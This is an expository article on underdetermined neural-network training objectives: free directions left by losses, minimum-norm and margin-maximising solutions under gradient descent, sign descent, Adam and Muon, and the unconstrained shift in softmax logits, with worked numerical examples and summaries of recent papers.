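# Underdetermined training objectives: why many network outputs reach the same loss, and what fills the part left free

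## How a loss can leave most of an output undetermined

A neural network is a mathematical function whose behaviour depends on adjustable numbers called weights. It takes an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, and computes a list of numbers called its output vector. Training is the search for weights that make these outputs useful. The loss is a formula that scores the outputs with a single number, where lower is better. Most networks train by gradient descent, which starts from a set of weights called the initialisation and adjusts them over many small steps. Each step computes the gradient, which gives the rate at which the loss would rise if each weight increased slightly, and then moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss.

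Many losses depend on the outputs only through a summary statistic, a quantity such as a sum, an average or a difference that carries less information than the outputs themselves. If y is the output vector and S(y) the summary statistic, the loss has the form

L(y) = ℓ(S(y))

for some function ℓ. Whenever S(y) = S(y′), it follows that L(y) = L(y′). This holds for any network, any amount of data and any length of training.

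A training objective is underdetermined when more than one combination of output values reaches the lowest loss. These combinations form the solution set. A free direction is a change to the outputs that leaves the loss the same. If a network has n outputs and the loss fixes k independent linear quantities, n − k independent free directions remain. For example, a network with 1,000 outputs and a loss that fixes ten independent averages has 990 free directions.

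### Three outputs that must sum to 6

Suppose a network has three outputs and the loss L = ½(y₁ + y₂ + y₃ − 6)². The output vectors (2, 2, 2), (6, 0, 0) and (10, −3, −1) all give zero loss. The outputs with zero loss form a plane in three-dimensional space, so there are two independent directions in which the output can change without changing the loss. One raises y₁ and lowers y₂ by the same amount, and the other does the same with y₂ and y₃.

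Gradient descent nevertheless ends at one particular point. Suppose it acts on the outputs directly, as if they were the weights, and starts from (1, 0, −1). The derivative of L with respect to each output is the current sum minus 6, so every step raises all three outputs equally. With a step size of 0.1, the first step adds 0.6 to each output and gives (1.6, 0.6, −0.4), and the second adds 0.42. The outputs converge to (3, 2, 1). Their sum has moved from 0 to 6, but the differences between them haven't changed. y₁ ends up larger than y₃ because it started larger, not because of any property of the target. Starting from (0, 0, 0) would have led to (2, 2, 2), the minimum-norm solution, meaning the one closest to zero.

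Losses on averages have practical uses. *Rethinking Learning from Label Proportions via Moment Matching* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies classifiers that learn to label individual examples from data that give only each label's share in a group. Election results are a typical case, since regional totals are public and ballots are secret. The classical method, proportion matching, averages the predictions over a group and compares the average with the known share. If one of two voters supports party A, predicted probabilities of (0.5, 0.5), (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9) for the two voters all match the known share exactly.

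The method works because one set of weights classifies every example, and similar examples appear in many groups with different shares. It is less accurate with larger groups, because the same number of examples then gives fewer known shares. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, proportion matching labelled 93.5% of test images correctly after training on random groups of 16, and 60.0% after training on groups of 128.

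Ma and colleagues add further statistics, computed from pairs, triples and larger sets of examples within a group. In the two-voter case, the probability that both support A must now be zero. That removes (0.5, 0.5) and (0.9, 0.1) but leaves (1, 0) and (0, 1), so the statistics still don't determine which voter supports A. They prove that adding statistics never enlarges the solution set, and that the set still contains the correct classifier if the network can represent it. They do not prove that the correct classifier is the only one left. Accuracy on the CIFAR-10 groups of 128 rose to 66.7%. On miniImageNet, a harder dataset, it fell from 10.0% to 8.5% at the same group size, so a smaller solution set does not guarantee that training reaches a better classifier.

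### An output that no loss depends on

In a real network gradient descent changes weights, and one weight usually influences several outputs. The part of a network whose weights do this is its shared layers. The smallest example has three weights and two outputs:

y₁ = a₁b and y₂ = a₂b.

All the weights start at 1, so both outputs start at 1. The loss is ½(y₁ − 2)², which does not involve y₂. If gradient descent acted on the outputs directly, y₂ would stay at 1.

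It does not stay there, because b belongs to both outputs. To follow the motion exactly, consider gradient flow, the idealised version of gradient descent with infinitely small steps. Writing r = 2 − y₁ for the remaining error, the weights change at the rates

da₁/dt = r·b, db/dt = r·a₁, da₂/dt = 0.

The rate of change of a₁² − b² is then 2a₁·rb − 2b·ra₁ = 0. This difference starts at zero and stays there, so a₁ and b remain equal. Training stops when a₁b = 2, which happens when a₁ = b = √2. The weight a₂ has not changed, but y₂ = a₂b has risen from 1 to √2, about 1.41.

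The starting outputs alone do not determine this value. Other weights also give (1, 1) at the start, but the same calculation gives a different end point for each.

| Starting weights (a₁, b, a₂) | Starting outputs (y₁, y₂) | Final outputs (y₁, y₂) |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 1) | (1, 1) | (2, 1.41) |
| (2, ½, 2) | (1, 1) | (2, 1.86) |
| (½, 2, ½) | (1, 1) | (2, 1.07) |

When b starts small, it has to grow by a large factor, and y₂ grows by the same factor. When b starts large, most of the adjustment is to a₁, and y₂ does not depend on a₁.

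Actual training takes finite steps. *λ-JEPA Spectral Anti-Collapse Regularization for Self-Supervised Learning* (2026) proves the conservation law for two-layer linear networks under gradient flow and notes that finite steps generally break it by an amount of the order of the step size squared. According to *The Map Behind the Flow* (2026), the resulting drift is systematically towards flatter regions of the loss. In the three-weight example, a step of size η multiplies a₁² − b² by 1 − η²r², so if a₁ and b start equal, they stay equal, and the value 1.41 does not change as long as training converges to y₁ = 2. The other two rows of the table would shift slightly.

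A more serious limit on the example is that modern networks often lack such a conserved quantity. *Conservation Laws for Modern Neural Architectures* (Tran, Bui and colleagues, 2026) proves that feedforward layers with the common activation functions GELU and SiLU conserve no quantity across all datasets except trivial constants. Layers with the SwiGLU activation do have conserved quantities, and so does the attention mechanism of language models. The formula for y₂ therefore does not hold in general, but the coupling remains, because any step that changes b also changes y₂, whether or not anything is conserved.

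### Losses built from finitely many measurements

In the examples so far, the loss left only a few numbers undetermined, but it can also leave most of a function undetermined. *Non-Uniqueness of Solutions in Neural Variational Methods* (Langer, 2026) studies networks that solve differential equations. The desired output is a whole curve or surface, but the loss measures it at only finitely many points. The paper's central lemma is short enough to give in full.

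Let H be a set of functions that contains every finite linear combination of its members. Let M be a linear map that takes a function u in H to a list of m numbers, the measurements. Suppose the loss depends on u only through them, so that J(u) = G(M(u)) for some function G. If H contains a function Φ that is not zero everywhere but has M(Φ) = 0, then

J(u + λΦ) = J(u)

for every u in H and every real number λ.

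The proof uses only the linearity of M: M(u + λΦ) = M(u) + λM(Φ) = M(u). The loss applies G to this value, so u + λΦ has the same loss as u. If u is a minimiser, so is every u + λΦ, and since λ can be arbitrarily large, some minimisers lie arbitrarily far from the true solution. In the example of the three outputs, M is the sum and (1, −1, 0) is one choice of Φ. Langer also points out that u need not be a minimiser. If training stops early, at any value of the loss, infinitely many other functions have that same loss.

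One of Langer's examples shows how far functions tied for the lowest loss can be from the correct solution. The equation u″ = 0 on the interval from 0 to 1, with u(0) = 0 and u(1) = 1, has a single solution, the straight line u(z) = z. The Deep Ritz method approximates it by minimising the average of half the squared slope, plus a penalty for missing the two end values. A computer can only average over a finite sample of N points. If a function meets both end values and is level in a tiny interval around each sampled point, its sampled slopes are all zero and so is its loss, whatever heights it reaches in between. The straight line has slope 1 everywhere and a loss of ½, so the correct solution does not minimise the sampled loss.

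The lemma assumes that H contains all linear combinations, which is true of networks of unlimited width but false of networks with a fixed number of weights. Langer answers that the ties persist whenever the network is large enough to represent u + λΦ. In the straight-line example, four weights are enough, because a network with one hidden unit can stay at 0 until after the last sampled point and then rise to 1, starting its rise anywhere in the remaining gap. A network with two weights can produce only straight lines and has a single minimiser. Langer leaves open whether a penalty on the size of the weights restores uniqueness in larger networks.

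### A free direction that makes the task easier

A designer can also introduce ties of this kind on purpose. Chen and Zhou (2026), in *Information Is Not Implementation*, analyse image generators that turn noise into an image in small steps. At each step the generator computes the direction to move in as b + Bf, where f is the network's output and b and B come from known formulas. Exactly one output is optimal when B only rescales f. Their Proposition 1 shows that when B is a projection, which deletes the component of f along some direction, more than one output is optimal and errors in the deleted direction do not increase the loss. For example, if B deletes the first of two coordinates and the correct second coordinate is 3, then (0, 3), (5, 3) and (−100, 3) are equally good.

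Chen and Zhou compare two designs that use the same information. In their setting, all clean images and noise vectors have the same norm, which determines exactly how the generator must move along the direction of its current position. One design adds the network's output to this known part, and the other projects the output before adding it. Suppose the data occupy only r of n dimensions and the network's outputs can span only d, where r ≤ d < n − r. Then only the projected design can reach zero avoidable error. The additive design's single optimal output varies in all n dimensions, whereas the projected design has a set of optimal outputs, including one that stays within the r dimensions of the data.

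The gain occurs only if the deleted direction changes with the input. If the projection is fixed, the lowest reachable error is the same as without a projection. These theorems concern what a network of limited capacity could represent, not which member of the set gradient descent would find.

### Outputs, functions and weights

A loss can leave the result undetermined in several ways, with different consequences. *Informative Fisher Modes in Neural Networks* (Ersoy, Ladewig and Wiesner, 2026) describes training as a chain of maps in which the weights determine a function, the function determines the few values that the task retains, and those values determine the error. Information can be lost at each step. The survey *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) similarly distinguishes changes to the weights that preserve only the loss, those that preserve the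 outputs on particular data, and those that preserve the whole function.

Some losses allow **different outputs on the training inputs**, as in the examples of the three numbers that sum to 6 and the two voters. Zhao and colleagues describe a network that produces a vector for each input, with a loss that depends only on the inner products between these vectors. Rotating all the vectors together changes the outputs without changing the loss. Anyone can see these differences by looking at the individual outputs on the training data.

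Different functions can agree on all the training inputs. For example, x and x³ are equal at −1, 0 and 1, but at 2 they give 2 and 8. If the training inputs are −1, 0 and 1, a loss on them fixes the outputs at those points but not elsewhere. Langer proves a version of this for Deep Ritz losses. If the loss is strictly convex in the measured values, all minimisers agree at the sampled points, though they may differ everywhere else.

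A related idea in applied work is underspecification. *Same Error, Different Function* (2026) calls a training pipeline underspecified when it can produce many distinct predictors that the usual validation data cannot separate but that behave differently in use. *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026) cites the best-known demonstration, by D'Amour and colleagues in 2022, in which predictors that performed equally well on held-out data diverged on stress tests. Equal performance is a weaker condition than equal outputs, since two classifiers can both be right 90% of the time but be wrong on different examples.

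**Different weights can give the same function.** In a network that multiplies its input by v and then by w, only the product matters. *The Thalweg and the Loss Landscape of Deep Linear Networks without Hessians* (2026) analyses this case for a target product of 1, where the minima form the curve vw = 1, which includes (1, 1) and (2, ½). Swapping two hidden units along with their connections also leaves the function unchanged, even in much larger networks. As *A Survey of Weight Space Learning* (2026) notes, such redundancy does not depend on the data or the loss, so more data or a better loss cannot remove it.

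A quantity is identifiable if the loss and the data fix it, either uniquely or up to a stated transformation. Zhao and colleagues report that for tanh networks, under known conditions, the function a network computes determines its weights up to reordering the hidden units and flipping signs. ReLU networks, which replace negative values inside the network with zero, can have further redundancies.

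Both of the last two kinds of multiplicity occur, and can be counted, in a model from Ersoy and colleagues. It has four weights and computes f(x) = a₁b₁x₁ + a₂b₂x₂. Suppose every training input has x₂ = 0, so that the data fix only the product a₁b₁. Near a typical solution with no weight equal to zero, one constraint on four weights leaves three free directions. One trades a₁ against b₁ and another trades a₂ against b₂, each without changing their product, so neither affects any prediction. The third changes a₂b₂, and with it the prediction for any later input where x₂ is not zero. Adding training inputs with varied x₂ fixes a₂b₂ too, leaving only the two trades. Overparameterised networks, which have more weights than they need to fit their training data exactly, have far more free directions, and counting them does not show how many affect predictions.

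Redundant weights can still affect later training. In the shared-weight example, the starting weights (1, 1, 1) and (2, ½, 2) gave identical outputs, but their outputs differed after one more round of training.

### Candidates for filling the free part

Something other than the loss determines the values it leaves open. Implicit bias usually means the tendency of a training procedure to reach some solutions rather than others. The three-output example is enough to show four possible sources of the values left open.

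Initialisation affects which solution training reaches, as already seen, since (1, 0, −1) leads to (3, 2, 1) and (0, 0, 0) leads to (2, 2, 2). The optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into steps, also affects it. If the optimiser gives the three outputs step sizes in the ratio 1 : 2 : 3, the start at (1, 0, −1) leads to (2, 2, 2) as well. The architecture, the fixed form of the network, restricts which outputs are possible. A network that can produce only multiples of (1, 2, 3) has one solution, (1, 2, 3). Other losses may constrain what the main one leaves free. For example, adding a loss that is minimised only when y₁ = 5 removes one of the two free directions.

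Pascanu, Lyle and colleagues (2025) argue in *Optimizers Qualitatively Alter Solutions And We Should Leverage This* that researchers have judged optimisers too much by their speed and too little by the solutions they reach. In one experiment, a small network learned three scrambled versions of a handwritten-digit task in sequence. From the same starting weights, training with the optimiser Shampoo produced internal representations that occupied fewer dimensions than those from two more common optimisers, and the network forgot less of the earlier tasks. The runs used separately tuned settings and did not hold the final loss equal, so the experiment shows that the optimiser affects the result of training, but not that it decides between solutions with exactly equal loss.

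Training has now reached (2, 2, 2) in two ways, from zero with equal steps and from (1, 0, −1) with unequal steps. An experimenter therefore cannot tell from a trained network's outputs alone which source filled the free part. To find out, the experimenter has to change one source and hold the others fixed.

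## Regression and classification with many exact solutions

For a linear model it is possible to calculate which of the tied solutions training reaches. Consider a model with two weights that predicts w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and a single training example with input (1, 2) and target 5. The loss is

L = ½(w₁ + 2w₂ − 5)²

and it is zero everywhere on the line w₁ + 2w₂ = 5. The squared error makes this an underdetermined least-squares problem, with (2, −1) as its free direction. The prediction for a new input (1, 0) is w₁ itself, which can be any number.

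### Gradient descent and the smallest solution

The gradient of this loss is (w₁ + 2w₂ − 5)(1, 2), so every step moves the weights along the vector (1, 2). Starting from (0, 0) with a step size of 0.1, the first step leads to (0.5, 1) and the second to (0.75, 1.5). The weights converge to (1, 2), the point on the line w₁ + 2w₂ = 5 closest to the origin.

The same holds for any number of examples and weights, as Zhao (2026) shows in *From Approximation to Emergence*. Let the rows of a matrix X be the training inputs, y the list of targets, and w the weights, so the loss is ½‖Xw − y‖². Suppose at least one w fits every target exactly.

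1. The gradient is Xᵀ(Xw − y), which is a weighted sum of the training inputs. Gradient descent from zero only ever adds such sums together, so w always remains a weighted sum of the training inputs.
2. Each step multiplies the error Xw − y by I − ηXXᵀ, where η is the step size. If η is below 2 divided by the largest eigenvalue of XXᵀ, the error shrinks to zero and w converges to an exact solution w*.
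3. Any other exact solution has the form w* + z with Xz = 0. That makes z perpendicular to every training input and therefore to w*. By Pythagoras, ‖w* + z‖² = ‖w*‖² + ‖z‖², which is larger than ‖w*‖².

Training never changes the part of w that is perpendicular to all the training inputs, whatever the starting point. For example, a starting point of (3, 0) is the sum of (0.6, 1.2), which lies along the input, and (2.4, −1.2), which is perpendicular to it. Training turns the first part into (1, 2) and leaves the second unchanged, so the weights end at (3.4, 0.8). This is the exact solution closest to the starting point. The prediction for (1, 0) is 3.4 instead of 1.

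Computing each gradient from a random subset of the data or adding momentum does not change the end point, because every update is still a weighted sum of training inputs. An explicit penalty can also select this solution. Adding ½λ(w₁² + w₂²) to the loss moves the minimum to 5/(5 + λ) times (1, 2), which approaches (1, 2) as λ shrinks to zero.

### Other routes to the same line

Sign descent uses only the sign of each coordinate of the gradient and moves every weight by the same amount. In the example, both weights rise equally from zero until they reach the line at (5/3, 5/3). The step size has to shrink for them to settle there, because with a fixed step of 1 the weights would alternate between (1, 1) and (2, 2) forever.

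The point (5/3, 5/3) is the solution whose largest weight is as small as possible. This match between the end point and the smallest solution does not hold for every regression problem. *Characterizing Implicit Bias in Terms of Optimization Geometry* (2018) studies steepest descent, a family of methods that includes gradient descent and a form of sign descent. Each method measures the length of a step in its own way. With squared loss, the end point can depend on the step size, and even infinitely small steps need not lead to the solution that is smallest by the method's own measure.

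A change in how the model stores its weights also changes the end point. Write each weight as a difference of squares, wᵢ = uᵢ² − vᵢ², start every uᵢ and vᵢ at a small number α, and run gradient flow on the u's and v's. Both weights start at exactly zero, as before, and the model can represent the same predictions. But the chain rule now multiplies the rate of change of uᵢ by uᵢ itself. With r = 5 − w₁ − 2w₂ for the remaining error, the rates are

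du₁/dt = 2r·u₁ and du₂/dt = 4r·u₂,

so both grow exponentially, and the logarithm of u₂ grows twice as fast as that of u₁. If α = 0.01, then by the end of training u₂ has grown by a factor of 158 and u₁ only by a factor of 12.6. The weights are (0.016, 2.492). As α shrinks to zero they approach (0, 2.5), the solution with the smallest sum of absolute values.

| Method | Final weights | Sum of absolute values | Euclidean norm | Largest weight | Prediction for (1, 0) |
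|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent from zero | (1, 2) | 3 | 2.24 | 2 | 1 |
| Sign descent from zero | (1.67, 1.67) | 3.33 | 2.36 | 1.67 | 1.67 |
| Difference of squares, very small α | about (0, 2.5) | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | about 0 |

Each method gives the smallest value in one of the three size columns, which show the ℓ1 norm (sum of absolute values), the ℓ2 norm (Euclidean length) and the ℓ∞ norm (largest absolute value).

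The training example does not determine which of the three predictions is best, because that depends on how the targets arise. If only k of the m true weights are nonzero, Zhao notes, minimising the ℓ1 norm recovers all the weights from on the order of k·log(m/k) examples for many kinds of random inputs. The minimum-ℓ2 solution is much worse in that case. With n random Gaussian inputs, it captures on average only a fraction n/m of the squared length of the true weights. The ℓ1 solution loses this advantage if the true weights are all of similar size.

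### Depth, initial scale and low rank

With the difference of squares, the size of the start matters even though the weights w₁ and w₂ begin at zero whatever α is.

| α | Final weights | Prediction for (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | (0.016, 2.492) | 0.016 |
| 0.1 | (0.155, 2.422) | 0.155 |
| 1 | (0.925, 2.038) | 0.925 |
| 10 | (1.000, 2.000) | 1.000 |

When α is large, u and v need to change only slightly to fit the target, so they grow almost linearly and give the same result as ordinary gradient descent. *Kernel and Rich Regimes in Overparametrized Models* (2020) works out, for any number of weights, how the solution changes from the minimum-ℓ2 solution when α is large to the minimum-ℓ1 solution as α shrinks to zero.

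The difference of squares acts like a two-layer network in which each unit connects to only one other, and a difference of cubes acts like a three-layer version. *Implicit Bias in Deep Linear Classification* (2020) reports the same transition from ℓ1 to ℓ2 for every depth from two upwards, but depth affects how far along that transition a given starting point lies. With matched starting values, u² = 0.01 in the two-layer version and u³ = 0.01 in the three-layer version, the final w₁ is 0.155 with squares and 0.048 with cubes, so the deeper model ends closer to the sparse solution.

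The same effect occurs in matrix factorisation. Suppose a symmetric 2 × 2 matrix has a 1 in its top-left corner and in both off-diagonal positions, and its last entry is unknown. Gradient descent on the entries themselves, starting from zero, leaves the unknown entry at 0 because it receives no gradient. If the matrix is instead written as YYᵀ and gradient descent starts from a tiny Y, the entry ends near 1. The completed matrix is then approximately rank one, meaning that its rows are nearly multiples of each other. The reason is again exponential growth. One direction in Y grows much faster than the other and fits the known entries while the other is still small.

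In 2017 Gunasekar and colleagues conjectured that, with infinitely small initial values and step sizes, such training always reaches the solution with the smallest nuclear norm. The nuclear norm is the sum of a matrix's singular values, the factors by which the matrix stretches space along perpendicular directions. Zhao reports that the conjecture does not hold in every case, and that gradient flow sometimes finds a matrix of even lower rank. For diagonal matrices, the nuclear norm reduces to the ℓ1 norm and the results for vectors apply. In general, the directions of stretching can rotate during training, and no simple norm describes the outcome.

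### Classification and the margin

Suppose next that the input (1, 2) has the label +1 instead of the target 5. A linear classifier computes the score w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ and assigns the label +1 if the score is positive and −1 if it is negative. The logistic loss for an example with label y is log(1 + e^(−y·score)), which is the cross-entropy loss for two classes.

If some w classifies every training example correctly, the data are linearly separable. Doubling such a w doubles every score and lowers the loss, so the loss approaches zero as the weights grow but never reaches zero at finite weights. The predicted label depends only on the direction of w, and the loss can approach zero along every direction that separates the data, so training selects one of these directions.

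The margin of w is its smallest value of y·score over the training examples, divided by the norm of w. With the ℓ2 norm, this is the distance from the decision boundary to the nearest example. For the single example (1, 2), the direction with the largest margin is (1, 2) under the ℓ2 norm, (1, 1) under the ℓ∞ norm, and (0, 1) under the ℓ1 norm. These match the directions of the three regression solutions because maximising the margin is equivalent to finding the smallest w with w₁ + 2w₂ ≥ 1. The choice of norm can change the predicted label of a new input. For (3, −2), the direction (1, 2) gives a score of −1, whereas (1, 1) gives +1.

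Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues proved in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (2017) that gradient descent converges to the direction with the largest ℓ2 margin. The result holds for any linearly separable dataset, any starting point and any sufficiently small step size, provided the loss has an exponential tail, as the logistic loss does.

With the loss e^(−y·score), each example contributes to the gradient in proportion to its own loss. As the weights grow, the examples with the smallest y·score dominate the gradient, because every other example's loss is exponentially smaller. So eventually gradient descent adds positive multiples of the examples nearest the boundary, each multiplied by its label. A direction built only from those examples, with equal y·score on all of them, satisfies the exact conditions for the largest ℓ2 margin.

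### How long the limit takes

The starting point permanently affects the solution in regression, but in separable classification its effect vanishes in the limit, though approaching that limit can take an extremely large number of steps. Soudry and colleagues show that after t steps the loss falls like 1/t, while for almost all datasets the error in the direction of the weights falls only like 1/log t, so halving that error requires squaring the number of steps.

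The running example shows how slow this is. Training starts at (3, 0) and minimises e^(−w₁−2w₂) with steps of size 1. As in regression, the part (2.4, −1.2) never changes, and only the part along (1, 2) grows. After a million steps the weights are about (5.5, 5.0), and after a trillion about (8.2, 10.5), still far from the ratio 1 : 2. The new input (3, −2) has a positive score at both times. By the theorem, its label will eventually become −1, but this takes more than 10²⁰ steps.

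In *Convergence of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, Nacson, Lee and Gunasekar (2018) improved the convergence rate to log(t)/√t for linear models with exponential loss by taking larger steps to compensate for the vanishing gradient. They also showed that losses with sufficiently heavy tails do not lead to the largest ℓ2 margin.

Slow growth of the margin might explain why networks sometimes improve after they have fitted their training data. Soudry and colleagues trained a convolutional network on CIFAR-10 for 4,000 epochs (passes through the data). Between epochs 50 and 4,000, the validation error fell from 12.4% to 8.9%. The validation loss rose from 0.52 to 1.18 over the same period, as the theory predicts, because growing weights increase the loss on the remaining mistakes. However, little of the drop in error came after a perfect fit. The error had already reached 9.1% by epoch 400,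 when the network still misclassified 0.07% of its training images.

*On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (2022) points to standard bounds under which predictors with large margins generalise well to new data. There is a separate dispute about whether good generalisation requires the optimiser's implicit bias at all.

### Adam and the size of the batch

Adam, one of the most widely used optimisers, keeps two running averages for every weight, one of the gradient and one of its square. It moves the weight by the first average divided by the square root of the second. If the gradient changes slowly, this quotient is close to +1 or −1, and Adam behaves like sign descent. In the regression example, the second coordinate of the gradient is always twice the first. The division removes this difference in size, so both weights move equally and Adam's path from zero also leads to (5/3,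 5/3).

Zhang and colleagues proved in 2024 that Adam, when training a linear model on separable data, selects the direction with the largest ℓ∞ margin. Their theorem assumes a decaying learning rate and gradients computed on the full dataset. It also omits the stability constant, a small number that practical versions of Adam add to the denominator to avoid division by zero. With the constant included, the gradients eventually become much smaller than it, so the denominator becomes nearly constant and Adam turns into a form of gradient descent. Theorists usually omit the constant because training normally stops long before this happens.

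Baek, Song and Yun's *Implicit Bias of Per-Sample Adam on Separable Data* (October 2025) showed that the ℓ∞ result can fail when Adam uses one example at a time. Adam then averages the squared gradients of individual examples, which differs from squaring the average gradient. One of the paper's datasets is (1, 1, 1, 1), (2, 2, 2, −2), (3, 3, −3, −3) and (4, −4, 4, −4), all with the label +1. Within each example the coordinates have the same size, so every weight gets the same denominator and Adam no longer adjusts the weights individually. Per-sample Adam converges to the solution with the largest ℓ2 margin, whereas full-batch Adam on the same data converges to the one with the largest ℓ∞ margin.

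The proof for such datasets assumes that the loss goes to zero, that the learning rate decays at a suitable polynomial rate, and that the examples are taken in a fixed cyclic order, though experiments with random orders gave the same direction. On other data, single-example Adam can behave differently. With ten random Gaussian points in 50 dimensions, it reached a direction with neither the largest ℓ2 nor the largest ℓ∞ margin, and on a dataset where each example has one dominant coordinate, it reached the ℓ∞ solution. For general data, Baek and colleagues characterise only a simplified version of the algorithm, in which the average of squared gradients has an extremely long memory. They also prove that Signum, which takes the sign of a running average of gradients, comes arbitrarily close to the largest ℓ∞ margin at any batch size if that average is long enough.

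### Networks with several layers

The theorems so far concern linear models. *The Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon on Smooth Homogeneous Neural Networks* (Gronich and Vardi, February 2026) extends some of them to homogeneous networks. A network is homogeneous of degree L if multiplying all its weights by a positive number c multiplies its output by c^L. A network of L layers with ReLU activations and no added constants has this property. As in linear models, the direction of the weights determines every label, so the margin is still meaningful.

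The theorem covers Adam and Muon. Muon is a newer optimiser for weight matrices, and developers have used it to train large language models. In its ideal form, it takes a running average of the gradient matrix and sets all the average's nonzero singular values to 1, so the update has the same strength in every direction. The theorem links Adam to the ℓ∞ margin and Muon to a margin based on the spectral norm, a matrix's largest singular value.

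The conclusion is weaker than in the linear case. The weights converge to a direction that meets the first-order conditions for the largest margin, but another direction may have a larger one. The assumptions are also strong:

- The network's output changes smoothly with the weights, which excludes ordinary ReLU networks but allows squared ReLU.
- The learning rate decays faster than t^(1/L − 1), though slowly enough for the weights to keep growing.
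- The direction of the weights converges, and the limit classifies every training example correctly.
- Training uses full-batch gradients and infinitely small steps, and Adam has no stability constant.

In experiments on 2,048 images of handwritten digits, two-layer networks had the largest ℓ2 margins when trained with normalised gradient descent, the largest ℓ∞ margins with Adam and Signum, and the largest spectral margins with Muon. Ordinary ReLU networks showed the same pattern, although the theorem does not cover them.

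Muon's ideal form takes too much computation for large matrices, so implementations approximate it with a few rounds of a polynomial formula. Wu, Mansouri and Zhu (2026) proved in *From Spectral to Frobenius* that this approximation changes the limit of training. With a fixed number of rounds and a positive stability constant, Muon on a linear classifier selects the same direction as gradient descent. This is because the formula only multiplies the gradient by a fixed number once the gradient is much smaller than the constant.

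One of their examples is the running example in matrix form, with the two coordinates swapped. The input is a 2 × 2 matrix with 2 and 1 on the diagonal. The ratio of the first diagonal weight to the second is 2 under gradient descent and 1 under ideal Muon. Under practical Muon it approaches 2 in the long run. But if the stability constant is zero, the usual five rounds give a ratio between 5/9 and 3/4, so the coordinate with the smaller input gets the larger weight.

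### The learning-rate schedule

Most practical learning-rate schedules decay more slowly than the theorems for Adam require. *Watch Your Step* (Gronich and Vardi, November 2026) analyses these slower schedules for learning rates proportional to t^α. Its results for a homogeneous network of degree 3 are as follows.

| Exponent α | What Adam selects |
|---|---|
| Below −0.67 | A direction meeting the conditions for the largest ℓ∞ margin |
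| From −0.67 to −0.17 | The same, if the direction of the gradient converges to one with no zero coordinate |
| Above −0.17, including a constant rate | A direction meeting the conditions for a weighted ℓ2 margin, with weights that differ between runs |

The running average of squared gradients causes the change. With the common setting β₂ = 0.999, this average cannot fall by more than 0.1% per step. When the learning rate decays slowly or not at all, the squared gradients fall slightly faster than that. Later gradients then add little to the average, and the large gradients from early training continue to determine the relative sizes of its entries. Adam becomes gradient descent with a separate step size for each weight, and early training fixes the ratios between these step sizes. Unequal step sizes also moved the end point in the example with three outputs, where the experimenter chose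 them.

As a result, Adam's final direction depends on the initialisation, unlike that of gradient descent on a linear classifier. For deep linear networks, Gronich and Vardi prove that no non-constant convex function, including any squared norm, describes the solution Adam reaches for every dataset and starting point in this regime. They also trained three-layer ReLU networks on 1,024 digit images and found the largest ℓ∞ margins with α = −0.7 and the smallest with the slowest-decaying schedules. The order was the same with Adam's usual stability constant of 10⁻⁸, in runs of up to a million steps. These results assume full-batch gradients, so they cannot yet be combined with the finding about single examples.

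### ReLU networks and large models

For some networks, no simple rule describes which solution training selects. Vardi and Shamir proved in 2021 that for ReLU networks trained by gradient flow on squared loss, even a single ReLU neuron, no explicit function of the weights can play the role that the norm plays in linear regression. One therefore cannot in general predict the selected solution by minimising a fixed quantity over the solution set, although gradient flow from a given starting point always ends at the same solution.

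The margin theorems do not cover large language models. Most assume that the training loss goes to zero, but the loss on a large text corpus has a floor above zero because the same opening words can have different continuations, and no model can give all of them probability one. A second reason is that many modern architectures are not homogeneous. Gronich and Vardi list non-homogeneous models among the open problems for Adam and Muon, along with ReLU networks and a proof that the direction of the weights converges.

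Training in practice also combines small batches, changing learning rates and weight decay. Weight decay shrinks the weights at every step, so it can favour solutions with smaller weights among those with equal loss. Xie and Li showed in 2024 that if AdamW, the version of Adam with weight decay, converges, it reaches a point that meets the first-order conditions for minimising the loss under a limit on the largest weight. No theorem yet covers all these features together in a transformer, the usual architecture of language models, after the finite number of steps used in practice.

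## The shift in the logits that softmax cannot see

A language model predicts text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. For every token in its vocabulary it computes a raw score, the logit. The softmax function then turns the logits z₁, …, z_V into probabilities:

pᵢ = e^(zᵢ) / (e^(z₁) + … + e^(z_V)).

Adding a constant c to every logit multiplies the numerator and denominator of the softmax by e^c, so the probabilities don't change. For example, the logits (2, 1, 0) and (102, 101, 100) both give probabilities of about 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. The cross-entropy loss is minus the logarithm of the correct token's probability, so it is also the same for both. It depends only on the differences between logits and leaves their common shift undetermined. Reward models, which learn to score answers from pairwise comparisons, have a similar free shift in their scores.

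### Why plain gradient descent leaves the average in place

The derivative of the loss with respect to zᵢ is pᵢ − yᵢ, where yᵢ is 1 for the correct token and 0 for the others. If the first of three tokens is correct, the gradient at (2, 1, 0) is (−0.335, 0.245, 0.090). These entries sum to zero because the probabilities and the labels each sum to one. Gradient descent acting on the logits directly would therefore raise the first and lower the other two, changing the differences between them but keeping their sum at 3. In the earlier example with three outputs, training instead changed the sum and preserved the differences.

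The last layer before a model's output produces a vector h, the final hidden state. Each token i has a weight vector eᵢ, its output embedding, and its logit is the inner product zᵢ = eᵢ·h. Adding the same vector a to every output embedding adds a·h to every logit and changes no prediction. The gradient for eᵢ is (pᵢ − yᵢ)h, and these gradients also sum to zero over the vocabulary. Plain gradient descent on the output embeddings therefore leaves their average, μ, at its initial value. Momentum doesn't change this, because a running average of gradients that sum to zero also sums to zero.

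### How Adam moves the average

Adam breaks the cancellation because it divides each weight's average gradient by its own denominator. On Adam's first step every quotient is +1 or −1. If Adam acted on the three logits directly with step size η, it would change them by +η, −η and −η, and their average would fall by η/3. With 50,000 tokens, one logit would rise and 49,999 would fall by the same amount.

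Later in training, Adam's denominators depend on how common each token is. Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk (2025) found in *Better Embeddings with Coupled Adam* that a token's average squared gradient is roughly proportional to its frequency in the training text. Because Adam divides by the square root of this average, a token 10,000 times rarer than another gets a step 100 times larger for the same gradient, so updates that would otherwise have cancelled move μ.

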